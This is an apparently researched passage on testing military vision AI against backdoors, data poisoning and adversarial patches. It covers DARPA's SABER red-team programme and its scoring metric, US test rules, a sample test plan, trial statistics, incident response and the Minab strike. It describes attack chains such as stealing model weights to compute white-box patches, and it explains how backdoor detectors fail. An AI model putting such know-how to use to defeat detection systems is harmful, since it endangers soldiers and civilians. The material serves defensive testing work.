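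Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates by the share of accuracy that the model keeps. If a repair lowers attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On road sign classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. A more elaborate method that corrects the model's internal signals scored above 0.9, but the triggers still worked about 7% of the time, so it may be safer to discard the model if it is meant for a targeting system.

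The report's main advice is to have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use, and to combine that with checks on data sources, ordinary computer security and monitoring once the models are in use.

### Records, signatures and comparisons

A record of data origin lists where each image came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. It should include a hash of each file, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them. A developer can then notice when the new owner of an expired website has replaced an image. But a hash can't reveal that an image or label was already wrong when someone recorded it, as with a mislabelled tank.

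A digital signature can protect a finished model as it protects video frames, by showing who signed the file and exposing any later change. This guards against impostor uploads and tampering by a hosting company. It can't detect a backdoor that the supplier or an insider added before signing, or one that the supplier unknowingly inherited from someone else's model.

Trusted reference sets are small collections of images that people have checked by hand. AutoDetect needs their clean images to learn which errors are normal, ODSCAN needs a few to try its patterns on, and an accuracy test needs their correct labels. A reference set can't expose a trigger that none of its images contain. If an attacker has poisoned the set, AutoDetect may learn to treat patches as normal.

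Comparing a new model with an earlier one works best when the new model is a lightly retrained version of one the army already trusts. The army has to keep its old models so that an inspector can subtract the old weights from the new ones and look for odd changes. In TrojAI's August 2022 round, using a reference model raised the AUC of the simple weight comparison from 0.90 to 0.96, but in the February 2023 round it made no useful difference. The comparison can't find a backdoor that both versions share, and inspectors can learn little from it about a model trained from scratch.

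A more demanding option is to repeat part of the training. In Su and colleagues' method, the training company saves the model at regular intervals and commits to those files before it learns which intervals the inspectors will check. The inspectors then rerun a random sample of the training and compare gradients. Different graphics cards round numbers differently, so the researchers first measure how much the gradients differ between legitimate runs and reject only larger differences. None of the attacks they tested succeeded under this check. Rerunning 5% of the training, with saved files 2,000 steps apart, added 14% to the computation.

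Detection depends on what inspectors measure and how often they compare the models. An older method measures only the overall distance between the company's saved model and the inspector's. With the ResNet, it missed 60% of the manipulations when inspectors compared the models after every step, and all of them when they compared every ten steps or less often.

Repeating the training requires a cooperative supplier and access to the training data, which may be impossible if the data are classified. It also can't detect poisoned images in the agreed training set. If the company trained honestly on those images, the inspectors' rerun would match its model, and they would miss the backdoor.

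## DARPA's SABER programme: testing the whole system with a red team

Each check described so far covers one part of a vision system, such as its training images, its detector or a filter in front of the detector. An army also needs to know whether an opponent could use a weakness in one part to stop a vehicle or make a mission fail. In 2025 DARPA announced a two-year programme to find out, called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). Its manager was Nathaniel Bastian, who had distinguished in a 2022 briefing between analysing a model and assessing a whole system and its mission. SABER attempts the wider assessment in the field.

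### Attacks that nobody had demonstrated in realistic conditions

According to DARPA's *SABER* web page, researchers showed as early as 2014 that they could manipulate a model by controlling its input. But they usually tested attacks in simulation, or in places where they had far more control than an opponent would have on a battlefield. Nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so DARPA considered the risk to fielded systems largely unknown.

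DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), criticises most laboratory results for assuming that the attacker already has the model's weights and controls exactly what the model receives. Neither assumption is likely to hold against a real drone, so DARPA treats published success rates as an upper bound and asks how close an opponent could come to that bound.

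RAND's printed patches fell far below that bound on the Jeep flights, but RAND tested them in isolation and didn't include attackers inside the network. An opponent who combines methods might do more damage than laboratory tests of single attacks suggest. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that researchers hadn't fully explored such combinations.

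The Pentagon has established procedures for testing a finished system's cybersecurity under realistic conditions, but had none for testing how it withstands attacks on its AI. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) said the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, tested procedures for using them, a suitable testing ground, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

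### A ground vehicle, a drone and four kinds of attack

SABER's red team combines adversarial AI, computer intrusion, physical objects such as patches, and electronic warfare, which uses radio and other emissions to disrupt or deceive sensors. DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain".

An attack counts only if it works through the vehicle's AI. The red team may break into a computer to copy the model's weights, or alter the sensor data so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it is not allowed to take over the steering directly. This rule stops SABER from repeating an ordinary cybersecurity test, but the results won't measure the total danger to the vehicle, because a real opponent would take over the steering directly if that were easier.

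The programme tests two systems, one after the other:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and thermal |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of missions completed |
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. It adds the contractors' new tools in the other three.

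Bastian argues that because the two systems differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, methods developed on both should also apply to new systems. Two examples are weak evidence for that. The systems also differ in so many ways that if a patch stops the ground vehicle but doesn't affect the drone, the team won't know whether height, speed or sensors caused the difference.

The contractors develop the tools, and one contractor is to combine them into a toolkit. A government team then carries out the attacks and measures their effect, while other research teams supply the vehicles. The government team therefore helps to assess its own attacks, although average speed and completed missions are measures that leave little room for lenient scoring.

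DARPA's rules on access are stricter than those of most laboratory studies. The red team gets no passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors in advance. But DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it would experiment with every level of access, from white-box to hidden-box, and vary how much information it provided about the system. Both statements can be true if the team starts with little and the organisers release more for particular runs.

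Varying the red team's access to the model's weights could show how much protection comes from keeping them secret. If the red team halves the vehicle's speed with the weights but barely slows it without them, the army should spend heavily on secrecy. Similar results in both cases would mean that secrecy offers little protection, as RAND's comparison on thumbnail pictures suggested. Nobody has published such a comparison for a complete military vehicle.

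Poisoning is also harder in SABER than in TNO's experiment, where the researchers could alter the training images directly. Each SABER exercise includes a working system for retraining the model, but DARPA did not guarantee bidders that the vehicle's developers would train on the data the red team had altered. The red team will test how well it can hide its attacks. A person supervises the vehicle during the tests, and the results will account for that person's decisions.

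### What a test of the model alone would miss

Bastian repeated in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers should look beyond the model, and his slides mark eight places where a red team could attack:

| Stage | What the red team could do |
|---|---|
| Collecting and storing data | Stage scenes that poison the training data, interfere with sensors, corrupt the sensor feed, or alter the database |
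| Building the model | Tamper with the model itself |
| Using the model | Degrade the live feed, probe the model for information, or show it a patch or trigger |

A tester who has only the finished model and a set of images can try patches and some probing, but needs the surrounding system to try the other attacks.

A test of the model alone can also exaggerate a weakness. If a patch makes the ground vehicle's camera miss a boulder, the model's score falls, but the vehicle still steers around the boulder at its usual speed if the lidar registers it. The test can also understate a weakness, because a patch that adds one false obstacle may hardly change mAP but may make the vehicle brake hard each time the obstacle appears.

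The red team might be able to slow a ground vehicle without causing a wrong detection. In Bastian's diagram of the vehicle, errors in perception pass through its map, its estimate of its own uncertainty and its route planner before they affect its speed. If the vehicle slows down when its estimated uncertainty is high, an attacker could slow it just by raising that estimate. AP would probably not reveal this, because the detector could still be identifying and locating objects correctly.

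Some attacks become possible only because of an earlier step. A team that copies the weights through a computer intrusion can then compute a white-box patch. In Bastian's drone example, electronic warfare cuts off human control, so the drone has to rely on its AI, and the red team then manipulates the data the AI receives. Testers who examined only the jamming might conclude that the drone can carry on without its operator, while those who examined only the detector might assume that an operator would catch its mistakes. Both could be correct, and the drone could still fail when the two attacks happened together.

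Other weaknesses appear only in certain places. One of DARPA's examples is poisoned data that make a model perform worse in one environment while it still does well on test ranges. A developer who checks the retrained model only on the usual range would approve it.

Simple arithmetic shows how a whole-system test can give a very different answer. Suppose a red team gets into the data store in 50% of attempts, its altered images reach the next training run 60% of the time, and the resulting backdoor then works in 80% of missions. A test of the poisoned model alone gives 80%. The chance that the whole attack works is

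0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24

or 24%. But an opponent may have several routes. With three independent routes that each work 24% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%.

Testing the whole system together makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. A vehicle may slow down because of an adversarial patch, or because of dust and low sun. The testers need comparable runs without an attack, and recordings from each stage of the system. Even then, the developers will probably have to test the parts separately to find out which one to repair.

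### Scoring the red team

DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

*R* = 1 / (θ_P · *P* + θ_T · *T* + θ_C · *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* is the time the red team needs to generate and deliver the attack, and *C* is the cost, both scaled from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1. A damaging, quick and cheap attack makes the bottom of the fraction small and *R* large.

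Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack reduces this to 8, so *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the denominator is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3, or 0.4, and *R* is 2.5. If the red team improves the attack and the vehicle averages 4 kilometres an hour, *P* falls to 0.2 and *R* rises 20% to 3.0.

In the call for proposals, DARPA expected *R* to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three of each exercise, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. Bastian's slides label the 20% figure the "metric" and the other two "goals". A 40% gain would be hard to achieve through damage alone, because if time and cost stayed the same, the red team would have to slow the vehicle to about 1 kilometre an hour.

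But the red team can also raise its score without doing more damage. With equal weights, the last three rows of this table all give the same score:

| | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| More damaging attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Same damage, less time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The third row is reasonable, because an attack that takes less time is more useful to an opponent. The last row is absurd, because a team that did nothing would match the best attack in the table and beat the original one, if doing nothing counts as zero time and zero cost.

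Giving damage more weight solves the problem in this example. With weights of 0.6 for *P* and 0.2 each for *T* and *C*, doing nothing scores 1.7. The original attack still scores 2.5, while the more damaging one scores 3.6, a gain of 43%. The same improvement in the attack can therefore count as 20% or 43%, depending on the weights. DARPA intends to adapt the weights to each exercise and to choose the scales for time and cost after seeing the baseline results. It should set both before the later experiments begin, or nobody will know how much of a gain came from the red team rather than from the scoring.

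Chance could affect *R* as much as the weights do. Suppose the drone completes 18 of 20 missions without an attack and 9 of 20 under attack. *P* is 0.5, but with so few flights, a standard 95% margin runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. With the same time and cost as before, and equal weights again, *R* could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.7, with a central estimate of 2.3. A 20% gain would raise that estimate to 2.8, so the red team could easily appear to meet or miss its target by luck.

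### Two mistakes in the slides

Bastian's slides list the drone's mission success rate as its normal measure (*B*) and its failure rate as the measure under attack (*N*), with *P* = *N* / *B*. Taken literally, this moves *P* the wrong way. The table shows what would happen to a drone that normally completes 90% of its missions:

| Missions completed under attack | *P* using the success rate | *P* using the failure rate |
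|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 18% | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.11 |

Using the failure rate would give a more damaging attack a lower score, and an attack that stopped every mission would push *P* above 1. In the original call for proposals, DARPA avoids this problem by defining *P* as the ratio of the same performance measure with and without an attack. It says that *P* lies between 0 and 1, and asks the red team to reduce the drone's success rate. The slides' written definition of *N*, the system's performance under attack, agrees with this. The table in the slides probably lists what the red team wants to increase instead of what goes into the formula.

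The slides also call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, which is backwards too. When a more damaging attack made the ground vehicle easier to stop, *R* rose from 2.5 to 3.0 and 1/*R* fell from 0.40 to 0.33, although the risk had grown. 1/*R* is closer to a measure of how well the system resists attack.

DARPA's call for proposals describes *R* as a measure of the government team's performance and makes no such claim about 1/*R*. *R* at least rises when attacks become more dangerous, but it doesn't measure risk either, because it leaves out how likely an opponent is to attack and how serious the consequences would be. A supply vehicle that arrives late and a drone that strikes the wrong building could produce the same *R*. *R* also can't be used to decide whether the ground vehicle or the drone is safer, since the weights and scales may differ.

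A higher *R* doesn't prove that the new tools work, either. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. But the red team will also get to know the vehicle over nine months and might do better in the last experiment even with its old tools. DARPA could check this by having another team, equally familiar with the vehicle, repeat the attack in month nine with only the old tools.

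The vehicle may also change. DARPA put defence outside the programme's scope, but said that the red team would share feedback with the vehicle's developers. If the developers use it to remove a weakness, *R* will fall, even though the test was meant to find that weakness. The most useful report would therefore give *P*, *T* and *C* separately, along with the red team's level of access and the version of the vehicle it attacked.

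### Contracts in 2026, but no published results

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, but the first two known contracts began on 1 February 2026. Three companies have confirmed or reported contracts:

| Company | Value | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | Tools for assessing military AI |
| Lockheed Martin | $4.7 million | Tools for assessing military AI |
| Kitware | $4 million | Attacks in the physical world, with Scientific Systems Company |

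The BAE Systems figure comes from the official award notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs instead of setting a fixed price, partly because there was little or no past experience for estimating the work. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a database entry for the Lockheed Martin contract, lists 51 bids. That contract ends on 31 January 2028, as does the BAE Systems contract (HigherGov, *HR001126CE030*, 2026). Kitware (2026) announced its two-year contract in May and said it would take part in field tests.

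Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that more contracts may follow. Its headline is a little misleading, because DARPA is paying the companies to develop attacks and ways to assess systems. DARPA told bidders it was not interested in defences. The announcements don't identify the company that will build the combined toolkit.

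If DARPA counts February 2026 as the first month, the ground vehicle experiments would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments would run from March to November 2027. Three of the eight experiments should have taken place by now, unless the schedule has slipped.

No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026, including any baseline, value of *R* or account of an attack that slowed the vehicle. Participants need Secret clearances and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the lack of published results isn't evidence that the attacks failed. Much of what the red team learns may go only to the programme's intended users, which include the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command. DARPA could publish the vehicle's loss of speed at each level of access without describing the attacks, but opponents would still learn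 how much they could gain from stealing the weights.

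## US rules for testing weapon-related AI, and a worked test plan

Military units don't have to wait for SABER's results before using a drone. The tests a vehicle classifier must pass before deployment depend on the Pentagon's rules and how strictly officials apply them.

The best-known US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further help once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that both kinds will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Patches, decoys and striped paint are countermeasures, and an adaptive opponent will change them, so a test that uses only old attacks hardly meets this standard. The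 directive also requires the armed services to design AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS points out that the previous version required testing to "ensure" these results, and he calls the new wording, "sufficient confidence", a softer requirement (Scharre 2023). However, the directive's separate section on testing still contains the words "to ensure". The newer wording is more realistic because no test can ensure that a model will withstand every attack, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

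Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. A modified weapon needs a new review if an opponent's expected countermeasures have changed substantially. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the directive's separate testing duties.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI project Maven, told Breaking Defense that this was enough time for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days,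 with publication only "where appropriate".

### The manual, the guidebook and the law

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), contains the clearest US requirement for the kind of checking described so far. Live fire testing examines whether a system can survive an attack. The manual requires survivability tests to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

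But the manual's glossary doesn't define counter-AI techniques. It defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, while NIST uses the term for model theft. Two test teams could therefore run different tests from the same list.

The manual also requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see. Their plans must account for malicious data poisoning, and they are to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the model's design and weights. Without the weights, they couldn't run a white-box attack. Under the manual, each programme chooses its own number of trials and pass mark. The manual excludes generative AI, so it covers an ordinary object detector but probably not a vision-language model.

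The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on testing a system while it is being built. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says in a presentation on the guidebook that instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks help people meet them.

Congress has added requirements through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses. It also requires a department-wide policy on AI security and a security framework for contractors. None of these provisions sets a pass mark for a detector.

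NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a draft of the next act would go further by putting some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and requiring the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. The bill was still unfinished in October 2026.

### A classifier that only recommends targets

Whether the directive covers a classifier depends on where the army installs it. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator. But it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so the same detector may be covered on an armed drone and exempt on an unarmed scout that reports targets to an artillery unit.

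| Document | Force | Detector on an armed drone | Same detector in an analyst's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Covered, even if it only recommends | Generally not covered |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding within the department | Covered | Covered if bought through the normal acquisition system |
| Testing guidebook | Advice | Relevant | Relevant |
| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Law, but mostly orders to write rules | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

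Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn defend this boundary in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. They argue that software recommending targets to commanders isn't a weapon system, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to weapon operators. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* instead argues for treating the whole chain of steps leading to an attack as a weapon system.

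For counter-AI checking, the second view makes more sense. A patch that fools the analyst's software can send a weapon to the wrong place even if the weapon works perfectly. The manual partly closes this gap because it applies to AI-enabled systems in general. However, its list of counter-AI tests appears under live fire testing, and a programme office could argue that the analyst's software doesn't need live fire tests. A purchaser should put the list in the contract to avoid this argument.

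### Pressure to test less

Several decisions since 2025 have made testing harder to defend. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The office issued Manual 5000.101 and decides on exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, including testing requirements. The directive and the manual are department policy, so the board could probably waive much of what they require. The law requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full production, but a vehicle detector will rarely count as a major programme on its own. Testing therefore has the weakest legal protection for the products that are easiest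 to release quickly.

The 30-day target applies to models that companies release to the public. It sets no deadline for a detector trained on an army's own images, though it may shape what commanders expect.

There is a serious case for moving fast. Suppose Russian trucks start appearing with painted stripes, and drones pass 100 of them a week. The old detector misses 60 and a retrained one misses 20, so each week spent testing the new detector means 40 more trucks go unseen. By the time a six-month test ends, the pattern may have changed again. Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a September 2026 memo. Under the memo, as described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

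Retraining in a hurry may produce a detector that makes a different and worse mistake. If the retraining data included mislabelled civilian lorries, the new model might find the striped trucks but also recommend attacking civilian lorries. Nobody can weigh the resulting civilian deaths against 40 missed trucks a week as if they were the same kind of harm. An opponent who knows the army retrains in a hurry also has a good opportunity to poison the retraining images.

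Preparing the test before the model is ready removes much of the conflict. The delay is partly organisational. In December 2025 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon's test policies weren't fully consistent with good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The counter-drone memo also allows temporary or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. An army could approve the retrained detector on these terms, using it to draw an operator's attention to striped trucks while testers check whether its labels are safe to rely on.

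There are too few people to run such a system. GAO's latest review, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined automatic target recognition among other projects. Oliverio reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

### A test plan in six phases

The Pentagon has long divided cybersecurity testing into six phases, four during development and two on the finished system. Although designed for computers and networks, the phases suit a vision model reasonably well. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that a new manual governs the four development phases, so a real programme should check their details against it.

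Suppose an army is buying a detector for an armed drone with a colour camera and an infrared camera. The detector recommends military trucks and tanks as targets, and an operator decides which, if any, to select. The limits in this plan are examples, and a real programme would set its own to suit the mission.

In the requirements phase, the team decides which errors caused by manipulation matter most, such as missing a military truck or recommending a civilian vehicle. These two errors need separate limits, because a detector that recommends every vehicle would never miss a truck. The team also states what the opponent can do, such as use roof patches up to two metres wide, paint whole vehicles, deploy decoys and steal the model's weights. Everyone signs the requirements before testing starts, so that nobody can relax a limit after seeing the results.

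The team then lists every place where an opponent could interfere, a step the Pentagon calls characterising the attack surface. For this drone, the list includes the training images, the borrowed backbone, both camera feeds, the software updates and the operator's screen. The evidence for this step is a diagram of the system, records of where the data came from and a list of everyone who can change the model.

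During cooperative vulnerability identification, testers and developers work together to find weaknesses. The testers search the training images for patches and wrong labels, and use trigger inversion to look for a backdoor in the finished model. They also compute white-box patches against this exact detector, with any filter switched on. This work is mostly digital, so they can make thousands of attempts. They keep the result for each image, the scores on clean images, and proof that the attacks work properly, such as a test showing that they always succeed when the size of the change is unlimited.

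An independent red team takes over for the adversarial developmental test. It prints the patches, paints vehicles, sets out decoys and attacks a prototype outdoors. Each hiding trial has two passes over the same truck, one without the manipulation and one with it. The system fails if it reports the truck on the clean pass but never on the manipulated one. If it misses the truck on the clean pass, the trial is discarded, but the miss counts against clean performance. To test for the other error, the red team manipulates a civilian vehicle or its surroundings, and the system fails if it recommends the vehicle only when the manipulation is present. The team keeps the original recordings from both cameras.

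In the next phase, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, operational testers examine the finished system with the developers' help. They test it on the images that the developers have never seen, try to load an altered model, and practise the fallback. They also repeat some tests on the drone's own processor, because compressing a model to fit a small computer can change its behaviour.

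In the adversarial assessment, the red team plays the opponent while an ordinary unit carries out a realistic mission. The operators don't know which passes contain a manipulation. The test measures whether the unit finds the truck or selects the wrong vehicle, which is the kind of question SABER was set up to study. The records must include what each operator saw and decided.

| Phase | Pass criterion | Who may stop release | What triggers a repeat |
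|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Each serious error has a limit and a planned test | Programme manager | New mission, target type or enemy countermeasure |
| Attack surface | Each entry point has an owner and a test | Official who accepts the security risk | New supplier, sensor or data source |
| Cooperative search for weaknesses | At least 90% of trucks found in clean images; no attack hides more than 20% of those; no unexplained backdoor alarm | Lead developmental tester | Any change to the weights, filter or confidence threshold |
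| Adversarial developmental test | No failures in 59 trials for each error | Official who approves the purchase | New altitude, camera or climate |
| Cooperative assessment of the finished system | Withheld images meet the same 90% limit; the system rejects every altered file; the fallback starts within ten seconds | Operational test agency | New processor, data link or operator display |
| Adversarial assessment | No failures in 299 trials for recommending civilian vehicles, and none in 59 for hidden trucks | Official who approves the purchase, after the testers report | A major change to the system or its use, or a serious incident |

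The plan gives testers more power than they usually have. In the US system, they mostly report their findings, and the official in charge of the purchase decides what to do. Under the plan, they can hold back a model at two points where a fault is still fairly easy to repair. If the drone could select targets itself, the directive's senior officials could also stop it.

The 20% limit on hidden trucks would be hard to meet. In tests on people seen from the ground, even PBCAT lost 17 points of AP to patches computed against it. A programme that can't meet the limit with the camera alone should tell the buyer, then test whether adding infrared lets it meet the limit.

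After a small retraining, the testers can rerun the digital attacks in a few days and add a short series of flights instead of repeating the full test. They have to compute new patches, though, because the old ones may fail against the new weights even if the model is no more secure. The earlier flights are evidence only about the old model.

### What 300 trials can show

The numbers 59 and 299 in the plan come from a short formula. If a system fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

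(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that a system with a 1% failure rate gets through 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher failure rate makes that result even less likely, so testers who see no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3 / *n*. A 1% limit requires at least 299 trials without a failure, and a 5% limit requires at least 59.

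Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good systems. The buyer can allow a failure or two by running a longer test. Passing the test in any row of this table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
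| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A system with a 0.5% failure rate, half the 1% limit, still fails the shortest test about four times in five. The buyer has to choose the row before testing starts. If the supplier can retry after a failure, a system at the 1% limit has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. Testers should therefore combine all results for the same version, or require a real change to the system before a new attempt.

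All these figures assume independent trials. Frames from the same flight are not independent, so each extra frame adds little information. The same is true of the neighbouring video frames in RAND's calculation.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If each flight supplies *m* frames, and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then *n* frames are worth about

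*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. Suppose a tester takes 30 frames from each of ten flights and sees no failures in the 300 frames.

| Similarity within a flight (ρ) | Independent trials the frames are worth | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The tester can't tell which row applies, because a test without failures can't show whether failures come in groups. The safe choice is to count each flight as one trial, so the plan counts trials on separate trucks and never counts frames.

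If the red team uses one printed patch on one truck all week, it learns mostly about that patch and that truck, even if the trials are separate. The team should vary the vehicles, copies of the patch, routes and times of day. At ten trials a day, 299 trials take 30 flying days. That is expensive, so the plan requires them only for the error most likely to kill civilians. Simulation can help the team choose which trials to fly, but even a thousand simulated passes can't replace real ones if the simulator reproduces the printing or the light inaccurately.

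The limit also applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test. Suppose the 299 trials include about 100 each with patches, paint and decoys. With no failures, the limit is 1% for the whole mixture but about 3% for each kind of attack. An opponent won't use the tester's mixture. If paint works best, the opponent will use it on every truck, so the buyer should look at the 3% limit.

The trials put no upper limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody tried. A new pattern could succeed every time against a detector that passed all 299 trials. In the Armory example, more trials with the weaker attack would not have exposed the defence's failure against the stronger one. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the red team time and full knowledge of the defence, and by paying it to find new attacks, but they can't express the remaining risk as a percentage.

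### Responding to an alarm

A model still needs to be monitored after it passes testing. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment.

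Suppose the drone's infrared camera shows a warm vehicle on a road where the colour detector detects nothing, and the disagreement lasts two seconds. The software should mark the detector's results for that stretch of road as unreliable and show the operator plain video from both cameras. No one should attack anything there based on the detector's label.

The crew can take the same first steps before knowing whether this is an attack or a malfunction, because the White House memorandum defines AI incident response to include both. RAND warned that it may be impossible to tell them apart at the time.

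Manual 5000.101 provides for returning to an earlier version of the model or a safer mode. The earlier version is a good fallback if a faulty update caused the problem, but a poor one against an adversarial patch, because two versions trained on similar images will probably share the weakness and may also share a backdoor. It is safer to stop using the colour detector for that task and rely on infrared and a person, although this is slower. Units should practise working this way, because an opponent could scatter cheap patches along a road just to make them switch the detector off.

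Human review works best when the reviewer looks at the original images before seeing the software's label, because the label may influence what they see. The army also needs enough reviewers for the alarms it expects. Since a filter can raise over 100 false alarms an hour, only lasting disagreements should reach a person.

Before anyone restarts the system, it should automatically save the evidence. For this drone, the evidence is the original video from both cameras for several minutes before and after the alarm, the boxes and confidence scores, the exact version of the model and the operator's actions. At 10 megabits a second, ten minutes of video takes up 750 megabytes per camera, which is small enough to keep. The unit should send a copy to the developers and warn others who use the same model.

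Investigators then try to reproduce the failure from the recording. If they can, they repair the model, repeat the relevant phases of the plan and return the model to use. If they can't, the detector should stay restricted for that kind of scene until someone finds the cause or the commander accepts the risk in writing. People should label the incident images by hand before anyone trains a model on them, because the opponent may have staged the scene to get those images into the training data.

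### The Minab strike

A vision system can pass all these checks and still contribute to a serious mistake. Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, finds and identifies objects in images and video. GAO describes it as a way to help commands locate objects and point analysts to unusual activity. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February 2026.

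One strike in that war hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, gives an estimate of 120 children killed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven's part in the strike, if any, has not been publicly established.

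If outdated intelligence was a cause, checks for manipulation would not have caught that part of the error. Suppose a record lists as military a building that has since become a school. The satellite image is genuine, so a patch filter finds nothing and the digital signature is valid. The detector has no backdoor, and radar and the camera both show a building. Records of data origin might show that the military label is ten years old, but that would help only if somebody had made a label's age a reason to stop.

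A rule about how recent the evidence must be could help. Before anyone approves a target, the software could require a recent image and a recent source on how the building is used, and block the target if either is missing. A person would also compare the new image with the old one for signs of change, such as a playground or a new wall between the building and the base. Testers can add this to the adversarial assessment by including a few places whose use has changed and counting how often the unit notices.

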